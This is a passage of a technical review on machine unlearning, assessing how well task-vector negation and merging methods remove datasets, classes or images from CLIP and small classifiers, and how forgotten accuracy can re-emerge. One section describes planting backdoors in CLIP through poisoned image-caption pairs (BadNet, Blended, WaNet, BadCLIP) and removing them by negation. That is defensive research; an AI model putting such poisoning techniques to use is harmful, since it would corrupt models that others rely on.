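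Lin and colleagues saw both effects when they made CLIP forget one class at a time. When ViT-L/14 forgot the ImageNet class "tailed frog", its accuracy on diamondback snakes rose from 46% to 66%. When it forgot beds in CIFAR-100, its accuracy on wardrobes fell from 62% to 23%. Such overlap is common. Liu and colleagues found high correlations between CLIP's ordinary task vectors for different datasets.

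Lin and colleagues call it knowledge re-emergence when a model regains something it had forgotten. This also happens with other unlearning methods. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) made an ordinary classifier forget nine CIFAR-100 classes, three per request. With one method, NegGrad, accuracy on the first three classes was 16% after the first request but rose back to 69% after the second. With another, SalUn, it rose from 1% to 16%. Models retrained without the classes stayed at 0%.

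*UnlearnCanvas* (2024) described an "unlearning rebound" in image generators. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) studies how images deleted from such generators reappear during later deletions, even without an attack or extra fine-tuning.

### How CATA combines the requests

Lin and colleagues' method, CATA, deals with each new request in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original CLIP's image encoder on the new forget set, for four passes over the data, and compute the task vector.
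2. Merge it with the vectors from all earlier requests as in TIES-Merging: keep the largest 30% of the changes in each vector, take a magnitude-weighted vote on the sign for each weight, and average only the changes that have the winning sign.
3. Subtract 0.7 times the result from the original CLIP.

In the example above, the third weight is an exact tie and stays unchanged. If the traffic-sign entry were −4 instead of −3, the negative sign would be chosen and the merged entry would be −4. Subtracting it would raise the third weight, although forgetting cars required lowering it. CATA therefore prevents opposing changes from cancelling by applying one request's change in full and dropping the other's, which doesn't reconcile the two requests.

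Every vector starts from the original CLIP, so the order of the requests doesn't affect the final model, apart from randomness in training. But the operator has to keep the original CLIP, which still contains all the information that people asked to have removed. Lin and colleagues also store every trimmed vector, and acknowledge that this may take a lot of memory over a long series of requests. Running totals would be enough, as with TIES-Merging.

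### Results for one request and for several

With a single request there is no vote, so CATA is ordinary negation with a trimmed vector. On RN101, a CLIP model built on a residual network instead of a Vision Transformer, CATA lowered accuracy on the chosen ImageNet class from 80% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 53.1% on the retained classes and from 81.2% to 79.0% on food photographs. The closest competitor, CLIP-LIP, had 2.0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 50.8% on the retained ones.

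In the main sequential test, CLIP had to forget tailed frogs, diamondbacks, barn spiders, briards (a dog breed) and Dungeness crabs, in that order. The table shows the results for ViT-B/32 after the fifth request.

| Method | Five forgotten classes, average | Other ImageNet classes | Food photographs | Re-emergence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4% | 59.4% | 82.1% | – |
| CATA | 0.4% | 54.3% | 77.2% | 0.0 |
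| Gradient ascent | 4.8% | 44.0% | 70.1% | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 43.6% | 63.9% | 78.0% | 5.2 |
| LIP | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 14.8 |

CATA clearly does best here, and its advantage is larger on ViT-L/14. There, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 3.6% and kept 70.2% on the others, down from 71.7%. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the other classes to 6.0%. Part of CATA's advantage may come simply from returning to the original model for each request, while the baselines kept editing a model that earlier requests had already changed.

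CATA also noticeably damages ViT-B/32. The model kept only 91.5% of its accuracy on the other ImageNet classes, so it would fail the 95% rule. Most of that loss came with the first request. Accuracy also fell from 30.3% to 26.4% on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions, and from 88.8% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10.

The results also vary between runs. In a longer test covering ten classes, ViT-B/32 again forgot tailed frogs first, and accuracy on the retained classes fell to 53.9%, compared with 56.2% in the main test. By the end, accuracy on each of the ten forgotten classes was between 0% and 6%, and accuracy on the rest was 55.2%, so further requests did little additional harm. Averaging probably helps, because it stops the total edit from growing with every request.

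### What the re-emergence measure misses

For each forgotten class, Lin and colleagues compare accuracy right after the request to forget it with accuracy at the end of the sequence, then average the differences across classes. Their figures match absolute differences, so a further drop in accuracy counts the same as an equal rise. Fine-tuning on retained images scores 5.2, mainly because accuracy on tailed frogs kept falling, from 56% to 40%.

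LIP's 14.8 comes from a single class, tailed frogs. The model classified 74% of those correctly but almost nothing else, so it was probably labelling most pictures "tailed frog" rather than recognising frogs again.

A low score can also result from weak forgetting. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) reports that, over 50 deletions from an image generator, the method whose deleted images came back least had also removed the least initially.

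The measure also doesn't reflect a class's accuracy between its own request and the end of the sequence. On CIFAR-100, CATA lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on beds from 90% to 0%. After the next request, for crabs, it rose to 26%, and it stayed near 25% for two more requests. It fell to 4% only after the last request, for wardrobes, probably because beds and wardrobes share features. The measure for this run was 2.0, although the model had recognised about a quarter of the beds for most of the sequence. Accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes fell from 74.9% to 50.6%.

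### Cancellation or dilution?

To test the sign vote, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a plain average of all the vectors. On ViT-B/32, accuracy then rose back to 16% on tailed frogs and from 2% to 8% on briards. Accuracy on crabs fell only to 34%, compared with 2% under CATA. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting changes that cancel each other.

A simpler possible cause is that CATA's edit is stronger, whether or not any signs conflict. With λ fixed at 0.7 and five requests, the plain average subtracts only 0.14 times each vector. For each weight, CATA divides by the number of vectors with a non-zero entry of the winning sign, which is usually much smaller than five. If trimming picked weights independently in each vector, a weight that survived in at least one of the five would survive in only 1.8 on average.

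The results fit this explanation. Under the plain average, accuracy on tailed frogs stayed at 0% for three requests, then rose to 4% and 16% as each vector's share shrank. Accuracy on the other ImageNet classes was also higher under the plain average than under CATA (57.8% compared with 54.3%), so a larger λ might have made the model forget more. Lin and colleagues varied λ for CATA and found that larger values reduced re-emergence. A fair test would choose λ separately for each rule so that both retained the same accuracy, but they report no such comparison.

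Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on CATA's regret, which is how much its total loss over the sequence exceeds that of the best single model. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and covers only the plain sum of the vectors, without the sign vote. They acknowledge that CATA doesn't formally guarantee deletion.

### Why the TIES-Merging steps may work better here

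The steps that CATA shares with TIES-Merging did poorly when all the vectors came from one forget set. There are reasons to expect them to do better when the vectors come from different forget sets, but Lin and colleagues didn't compare the two cases.

TIES-Merging was designed to merge vectors from different tasks, and separate forget requests are closer to that case. A plain average would shrink a change needed only to forget frogs. Kim and colleagues attribute opposite signs within a single forget set to training settings, but across requests, opposite signs may also reflect a real conflict.

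The closest evidence comes from multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 small add-ons called adapters, each to make the model forget something different, and merged them using several rules. The table gives accuracy on visual questions for Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored about 89% on both sets before unlearning.

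| Merging rule | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 42.8% | 76.5% |
| TIES-Merging | 39.5% | 78.8% |
| DARE | 36.7% | 80.1% |
| TSV | 34.9% | 81.7% |
| MCU (Wang and colleagues) | 31.4% | 85.4% |

The model forgot more and retained more with TIES-Merging than with task arithmetic, so a stronger edit alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. TIES-Merging also did better on text-only questions and on a second model. But three newer merging rules did better still in the table. The adapters being merged came from training the model to fail on the forget set, not from negation.

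Wang and colleagues also found that forgetting one target can help the model forget another. When they left one adapter out of the merge, the model still partly forgot that adapter's target. Their method, MCU, is meant to remove the conflicts between adapters while keeping this effect.

Conflicts aren't inevitable. *MLUBench* (2026) describes five adapters that each taught a model to refuse questions about a different subject. Adding the adapters together produced slightly better forgetting than using them separately. The paper attributes this to all five having learned the same behaviour, refusing to answer.

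### Merging models that have each forgotten a class

Another option is to make separate copies of CLIP forget one class each and then merge the copies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in a small supplementary test on CIFAR-10 in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*. Their method uses three steps in place of negation. It first trains selected layers to lower the match between the unwanted images and their caption, then fine-tunes on similar images that the model should keep, and finally averages the weights with those of the original CLIP.

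| Model | Airplane | Ship | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Forgot airplane only | 0.0% | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Forgot ship only | 78.5% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| Merged: airplane and ship | 10.0% | 10.0% | 58.4% |
| Merged: airplane, ship and cat | 5.7% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

Merging raised accuracy on airplanes and ships slightly, but only to chance (10%). Adding the model that had forgotten cats lowered both again. Average accuracy on the seven classes that were not meant to be forgotten was 71.1% in the original model and 66.4% in the three-way merge, with a large drop for dogs and a gain for frogs. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one combination of three classes, so it doesn't show what would happen with ten classes or with whole datasets like SUN397.

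### Removing a contribution that someone merged in

Exact removal is possible when each dataset's contribution was separate from the start. If a developer fine-tunes a copy of a model on each of T datasets and adds up the task vectors, the merged model is

θ = θ_pre + τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T.

Subtracting τ_u gives exactly the model the developer would have built without dataset u, because no other task vector depends on u. *Diffusion Soup* (2024) gives the equivalent formula for weighted averages of image generators. If the model trained on source i has weights w_i and a share k_i of the average w, removing it leaves (w − k_i w_i)/(1 − k_i).

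Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, applied this to as many as 2,500 fine-tuned language models. They keep only the merged model. When a deletion request arrives, they retrain the vector for the data to be deleted and subtract it. The data must still be available, and the retraining must reproduce the same weights, using the same random seed, software and hardware.

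Plain merging works badly with many models. With 200 models, each trained on questions about a different fictional author, the merged model was no better than the model before fine-tuning. Other methods recover the lost accuracy with masks that select which weights to use for each task, but those masks depend on the merged model. Deleting one task changes that model, so the masks for all the other tasks have to be rebuilt by retraining. TIES-Merging has the same problem, because removing one vector can change the sign it chooses for a weight.

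Kuo and colleagues' solution, SIFT-Masks, assigns every weight a random sign before any training. During fine-tuning, the method resets to zero any change that goes against a weight's assigned sign. The mask for a task records which weights changed, so it depends on that task alone. It takes one bit per weight, or 1/32 of the space of a normal model. To answer a question from one task, the model uses only the merged changes that the task's mask selects. With the 200 authors, this kept the average probability of the correct answer at 99%.

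If every deletion requires retraining all the remaining tasks, removing 500 tasks one by one takes about 125,000 task trainings. SIFT-Masks needs only 499, about 250 times fewer.

None of this works for what CLIP learned in pre-training. Each training step started from weights that all the earlier images had shaped, and the loss compared each picture with the captions of all the others in its batch. The effect of a car photograph therefore depended on the other images and captions, so it was not a separate vector added to the model. Tang and colleagues likewise point out that fine-tuning on forget and retain images together doesn't produce the sum of two separate vectors. Kuo and colleagues explicitly exclude pre-trained starting models from their guarantee.

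A task vector for Cars comes from fine-tuning CLIP, so it is not part of the original weights. If a company had merged that vector into CLIP, subtracting it would undo the merge exactly, and ViT-B/32 would return to its original 59.6% accuracy on Cars.

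## Has the dataset's influence been removed, or only the accuracy lowered?

The CLIP experiments show that subtracting a task vector lowers accuracy on a dataset, but they don't establish that it removes the dataset's influence, because there is no CLIP model trained without that dataset for comparison. Some of the eight forget sets may have had no influence to remove, since their images hardly occur in CLIP's training data. Smaller classifiers take little enough compute to retrain without the forgotten data. In tests on those classifiers, subtracting a task vector gave results close to the retrained model's in one case and far from them in others.

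### Were the forget sets in CLIP's training data?

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 of their test datasets. They used an automatic detector to find likely duplicates, then inspected these and set a similarity threshold for each dataset. The median overlap was 2.2%. Leaving out the duplicates rarely changed CLIP's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated benefit from overlap was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs.

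Nine datasets, including MNIST and GTSRB, had no detected overlap. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) notes that the same analysis found no overlap that significantly raised accuracy on DTD.

CLIP may learn little about a task even from test images that appear in its training data, because it learns from the captions that came with them. Country211 tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. The detector found 21.5% of Country211's images in the training data, but this overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions often didn't mention the place.

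Radford and colleagues could not check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images. The duplicates may also be easier or harder than the other images, which would hide their effect. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) says their analysis is not rigorous and warns that the full training data may contain more overlap. Its own check used YFCC100M, a public photo collection partly included in CLIP's training data, and covered robustness tests rather than the eight forget sets.

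The evidence is clearest for MNIST. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits and found almost none, yet their best model classified 88% of the digits correctly. CLIP probably learned to read digits from other pictures, such as the digitally rendered text that is common there. Retraining CLIP without MNIST would therefore produce much the same model, and ViT-L/14 would still classify about 76% of the digits correctly. The standard definition of unlearning requires a model to match one retrained without the dataset. By that definition CLIP had almost nothing to unlearn, and lowering its accuracy on MNIST moves it further from the retrained model.

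A different reference would be a CLIP trained without any pictures of digits, or without any pictures of cars. This is what Triantafillou and colleagues mean by "unlearning", as opposed to "untraining". They acknowledge that for large pre-trained models, researchers often don't know which training examples produced a behaviour, and that the forget set may not be part of the training data. Their definition would need broadening to cover that case. Training such a reference would also require finding every picture of a car among the 400 million training pictures.

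### What 0% accuracy on MNIST means

Kim and colleagues used linearised fine-tuning and NegMerge to reduce ViT-B/32's accuracy on MNIST to 0.0%. The model classified fewer than five of the 10,000 test images correctly, while random guessing would get about 1,000 right.

A model that knows nothing about digits doesn't have to guess evenly. It might answer "seven" every time. But if its answers don't depend on which digit is in the picture, its expected accuracy is

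Σ_c Pr(digit = c) · Pr(answer = c),

which is 10% when all ten digits are equally common, whatever the model's favourite answers are. The digits in MNIST are almost equally common, so such a model would score between about 9% and 11%. A score of 0.0% means that the answers do depend on the digit. The image encoder still tells digits apart, and the model consistently avoids the right caption.

Luck is a poor explanation for accuracy this low across several datasets. A model that had never seen a digit could in principle score this low on one dataset by accident. If it sorted the shapes into the right ten groups but matched the groups to captions at random, it would get every group wrong about 37% of the time. But NegMerge also left accuracy at 0.0% on EuroSAT and 0.7% on SVHN, and the other merging rules gave similar results.

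The way negation works gives a reason to doubt that the dataset's influence has been removed. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of −log(1/10), or about 2.3. Subtracting the task vector raises the loss, and nothing stops it at 2.3, because the rule for choosing how much to subtract only requires the model to keep 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. If the average loss goes above 2.3, the model must be giving the correct digit a probability below 1/10 on at least some images.

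If the model is always wrong, a user could still exploit its answers. Ruling out the digit it picks improves a blind guess from 10% to 11%. If it makes the same mistake each time, such as calling every 3 an 8, the user could recover much more by swapping the captions. Kim and colleagues report how often the model is right but not which wrong digits it chooses, so the amount of recoverable information is unknown.

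A smaller λ could bring accuracy to exactly 10%, but that wouldn't prove that the model can no longer recognise the digits either. It might still recognise some and consistently mislabel others.

An ordinary classifier that has to forget one whole class should score 0% on that class. Kim and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, without one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and it scored 0% on the class it had never learned to predict. Negating the single best task vector left 0.1% accuracy on that class, and NegMerge left 0.8%. But both edits considerably damaged performance elsewhere. Test accuracy was 80.6% with the single vector and 81.8% with NegMerge, compared with 92.5% for the retrained model.

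### Forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10

The most favourable comparison with a retrained model uses a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images as the forget set. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on the retained training images, the forgotten ones and the test images, along with a membership-inference score. The "average gap" is the mean distance from the retrained model on these four measures, so lower is better.

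| Method | Retained | Forgotten | Test | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100.00% | 94.76% | 94.26% | 12.88% | 0 |
| NegMerge | 99.15% | 96.63% | 92.71% | 12.87% | 1.07 |
| SalUn, using all data | 99.62% | 97.15% | 93.93% | 14.39% | 1.15 |
| Single best vector | 98.36% | 94.85% | 91.49% | 10.91% | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 98.70% | 95.83% | 92.36% | 10.14% | 1.75 |
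| TIES-Merging | 98.38% | 95.45% | 92.23% | 9.36% | 1.96 |
| MagMax | 98.38% | 97.97% | 91.53% | 8.45% | 3.00 |
| Random labels, forget set only | 99.99% | 99.98% | 95.04% | 2.15% | 4.19 |

SalUn trains the weights most relevant to the forget set on wrong labels. When it could use only the forget set, as NegMerge does, its average gap from the retrained model was 2.20. The model in the last row still classified almost every image it was meant to forget correctly, so its gap of about 4 is roughly what a method would get if it achieved nothing. NegMerge's gap is about three quarters smaller than that.

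The membership-inference attack uses the model's response to an image, such as its confidence, to predict whether the image was in the training data. A model is often more confident about images it trained on. The score is the percentage of forgotten images that the attack classifies as not in the training data.

None of the forgotten images were in the retrained model's training data, so a perfect attack would score 100% on it. The attack scored 12.88%, meaning it wrongly identified 87% of the forgotten images as training images. The retrained model is presumably just as confident about most ordinary cats and trucks as it is about the ones it trained on. Matching the retrained model's score therefore shows that this attack can't distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one, but a stronger attack might.

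NegMerge's first place depends entirely on the membership score. Averaged over the three accuracies alone, the gap to the retrained model is 1.03 for SalUn, 1.42 for both NegMerge and uniform merging, 1.45 for TIES-Merging and 1.50 for the single best vector. NegMerge's membership score is within 0.01 points of the retrained model's, but its standard deviation across three trials was 1.29, so a match that close is partly luck. The single best vector comes closest to the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images.

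### Harder tests with a retrained reference

The results are worse when the forget set is larger or the task is harder. For randomly chosen images, a good measure of selective forgetting is accuracy on the retained training images minus accuracy on the forgotten ones. The table gives this difference in percentage points, followed by the average gap. All these tests used ResNet-18.

| Test | Retrained | Single best | NegMerge | Gap, single best | Gap, NegMerge |
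|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% forgotten | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% forgotten | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.50 | 5.20 |
| CUB, 10% forgotten | 22.1 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 7.41 | 7.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% forgotten | 36.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 17.54 | 17.46 |

After NegMerge was used to forget half of CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 96.5% on the forgotten images, almost the same as the 96.8% on the retained ones. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 71.9% on the forgotten images and 76.0% on the retained ones, compared with 63.6% and almost 100% for the retrained model. Negation lowered the Tiny ImageNet model's accuracy on the images it was supposed to retain as well as those it was supposed to forget.

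On CUB, the bird dataset, about two thirds of NegMerge's gap comes from the membership score. After negation, the attack classified all the forgotten images as unseen in training, compared with 80% for the retrained model. Exceeding the retrained model's rate can also be a privacy problem, because an image that looks unusually unfamiliar to a model may stand out as one that somebody asked to delete.

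The CUB results also look odd because the retrained model scored 56.4% on the forgotten images but 74.6% on the test images. It wasn't trained on either set, and the forgotten images were a random tenth of the training data, so they should be about as hard as the test images. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference.

NegMerge had a smaller average gap from the retrained model than the single best vector did in all four tests. But in three of them, the two methods were much closer to each other than to the retrained model, so a better merging rule did little to make negation behave like retraining.

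### Why random images are difficult to remove

Triantafillou and colleagues describe a measure of memorisation that helps to explain these results. For a training image x_i with label y_i, it is

mem(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, trained on D] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, trained on D without x_i].

If the score is close to zero, the model would have classified the image correctly without training on it, so removing that image's influence should change almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 test, leaving out a random tenth of the images lowered accuracy on them by only about five points. The edit should leave the model's answer unchanged for most of those images and make it wrong for a few unusual ones. A task vector comes from training on all the images together, so it is poorly suited to making this distinction.

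Tang and colleagues had the same difficulty with Unmerge, which relies on directions that mainly the forget images use. A random sample of images has no such directions, because it contains the same kinds of things as the remaining images. When the forget images were a random sample, Unmerge and NegGrad+, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on retained images, left the model almost unchanged.

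Two methods that train on wrong labels made the forgotten images easier to pick out. A membership attack was right 84% to 88% of the time on the resulting models, compared with 63% to 68% on the retrained model.

In another test, the request was to forget half the images of each of five kinds of tree. Unmerge lowered accuracy on both halves alike, since nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. None of the methods in these two tests reproduced the results of retraining.

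When whole classes were to be forgotten, where negation should do better, Tang and colleagues also measured the distance between the features of forgotten and retained images in each network's last layer before the classifier. In a network retrained without those classes, the features of their images mix with those of the other images, so the distance is small.

On a pre-trained ResNet-50 that had to forget trees, this distance differed from the retrained model's by a relative 0.22 before any editing, averaged over four ways of measuring it. Negating one vector, or merging several with NegMerge, raised the difference to about 0.67. Negation lowered accuracy on the trees but moved the features away from the retrained model's. Unmerge also moved them slightly away in this case, raising the difference to between 0.25 and 0.32.

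Comparing the weights directly would not show whether the dataset's influence has been removed, because random variation in training hides almost all of the difference that the forgotten images make. Two networks that Tang and colleagues retrained independently on the same data differed by 72% to 73%, measured relative to their task vectors. The network that had not forgotten anything differed from a retrained one by only slightly more, 75%.

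### Removing a backdoor whose source is known

Backdoors offer a cleaner test on CLIP itself, because researchers plant the unwanted behaviour and know which data caused it. A model without the backdoor doesn't respond to the trigger, so an attack success rate of 0% is the correct target, unlike an accuracy of 0% on MNIST.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* introduced a method called TBAR for unlearning backdoors. In the first experiments, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on datasets in which 3% of the images carried a trigger, such as a small patch, and a false label. They then trained the poisoned model further on 2,000 other images with the same trigger, and subtracted the resulting task vector from the poisoned model's weights. This removed about 99% of the backdoor's effect, and the model kept an average of 96% of its accuracy on clean images.

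A larger experiment poisoned CLIP through 500,000 image-caption pairs and used 1,500 triggered examples to remove the backdoor. The table shows results for ViT-L/14, which had 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet before the poisoning.

| Attack | ImageNet accuracy, poisoned → edited | Attack success, poisoned → edited |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet (visible patch) | 74.9% → 74.2% | 99.9% → 0.1% |
| Blended (faint noise) | 74.8% → 74.3% | 99.9% → 0.2% |
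| WaNet (slight warping) | 74.8% → 74.1% | 99.8% → 0.2% |
| BadCLIP (optimised patch) | 74.8% → 72.7% | 100.0% → 0.1% |

Removing the backdoor is the best evidence that negation can undo something CLIP learned from particular data. The subtracted vector was computed from images other than the poisoned ones, so the edit removed the general response to the trigger rather than memorized details of individual images. A vector from a poisoned ImageNet model also removed between 95% and almost 100% of the effect of the same type of attack on models trained on CIFAR-100 and SUN397.

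The method works less reliably when the defender doesn't know the trigger. In that case, the researchers used another method to reconstruct a likely trigger from the poisoned model. On ViT-L/14, the visible patch attack still succeeded 15.3% of the time. The reconstruction method can't detect BadCLIP at all.

A backdoor is also easy to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, because clean images don't contain the trigger and so the model never needs its response to the trigger for anything else. Recognising a car, by contrast, depends on features such as wheels and windows that CLIP needs for many other pictures. The tests measure how often the trigger works after the edit, not whether any trace of the poisoned data remains in the weights.

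### Forgotten accuracy can come back

A model can fail on a dataset while still retaining most of what it needs to do well on it. One test is to train the model a little more and check whether the ability returns faster than it would if the dataset's influence were gone.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this on small vision classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 had to forget a tenth of CIFAR-10's airplane images, chosen because they were atypical. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these images to around 50%, the same as in a model retrained without them, so the unlearning looked perfect by this measure. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on only the retained images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%.

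The unlearned models must have kept information about those particular airplanes, because the retrained model did not learn it from the retained images alone. The choice of atypical images matters because the retrained model gets most typical ones right anyway, and unlearned models behave much like it on those. A test on random images, such as the CIFAR-10 comparison of Kim and colleagues, consists mostly of typical ones and could easily miss this kind of retained information.

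Siddiqui and colleagues found that a greater distance between the unlearned model's weights and the original weights predicted better resistance to recovery. They then designed methods to push the weights away from the original, and the resulting models were the most resistant, which suggests that the link is not a coincidence.

Another predictor was linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between two models. Negation almost guarantees this connection to the original model, because the search for λ moves along a straight line from it. If ImageNet accuracy falls steadily along that line, every point up to the chosen λ keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy.

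This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' argument for NegMerge, in which they count staying close to the original weights as an advantage. Staying close may well protect the model's other abilities, but if Siddiqui and colleagues' results apply here, it would also make the forgotten ability easier to recover.

NegMerge may not stay closer to the original weights than other merging rules do. It changes only 5% to 10% of the weights, but a larger λ can make those changes big. Kim and colleagues report how many weights change, but not the total distance from the original weights.

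It's also unclear how far the results apply to negated CLIP models. Siddiqui and colleagues studied the removal of specific training images from ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and didn't include negation among the methods they compared. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues report a recovery test on a negated CLIP. In the closest evidence, some classes partly returned when Lin and colleagues subtracted vectors for later requests, but those edits changed the weights very differently from ordinary fine-tuning.

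A fair recovery test on CLIP would also be harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on ImageNet might improve accuracy on Cars because ImageNet contains vehicles. Unless we had a CLIP model never trained on images of cars to compare against, it would be difficult to tell new learning from recovered knowledge.

### When lower accuracy is enough

Whether the dataset's influence has been removed doesn't matter very much if a company only wants its product to stop doing something. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-L/14 could pick the right name for 59.2% of celebrity photographs when choosing from 100 names, and for 43.3% when choosing from 1,000. A company that wants an image-search service that doesn't identify people needs to know whether users can still get names out of it.

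Triantafillou and colleagues support part of this reply. They argue that membership inference is the wrong test when the aim is to remove a dangerous behaviour, since a model could pass the test and still have the behaviour. A model that does not resemble any model retrained without the dataset could also be satisfactory if it reliably fails at the unwanted task.

Whether low accuracy is enough depends on what access people have to the model. If users can only send pictures to a service with fixed captions, low accuracy on those captions may be all the company needs. If users can write their own captions, they might find wording that works better, or infer the right answer from the model's consistent avoidance of it. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to try to restore its accuracy, and for OpenAI's CLIP they could also download the original.

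Lowering accuracy is the wrong goal when a person asks for their photographs to be deleted. Tang and colleagues state in their ethics section that nobody should present an approximate method as a guarantee of deletion, and the tests of negation so far give no reason to exempt that method.
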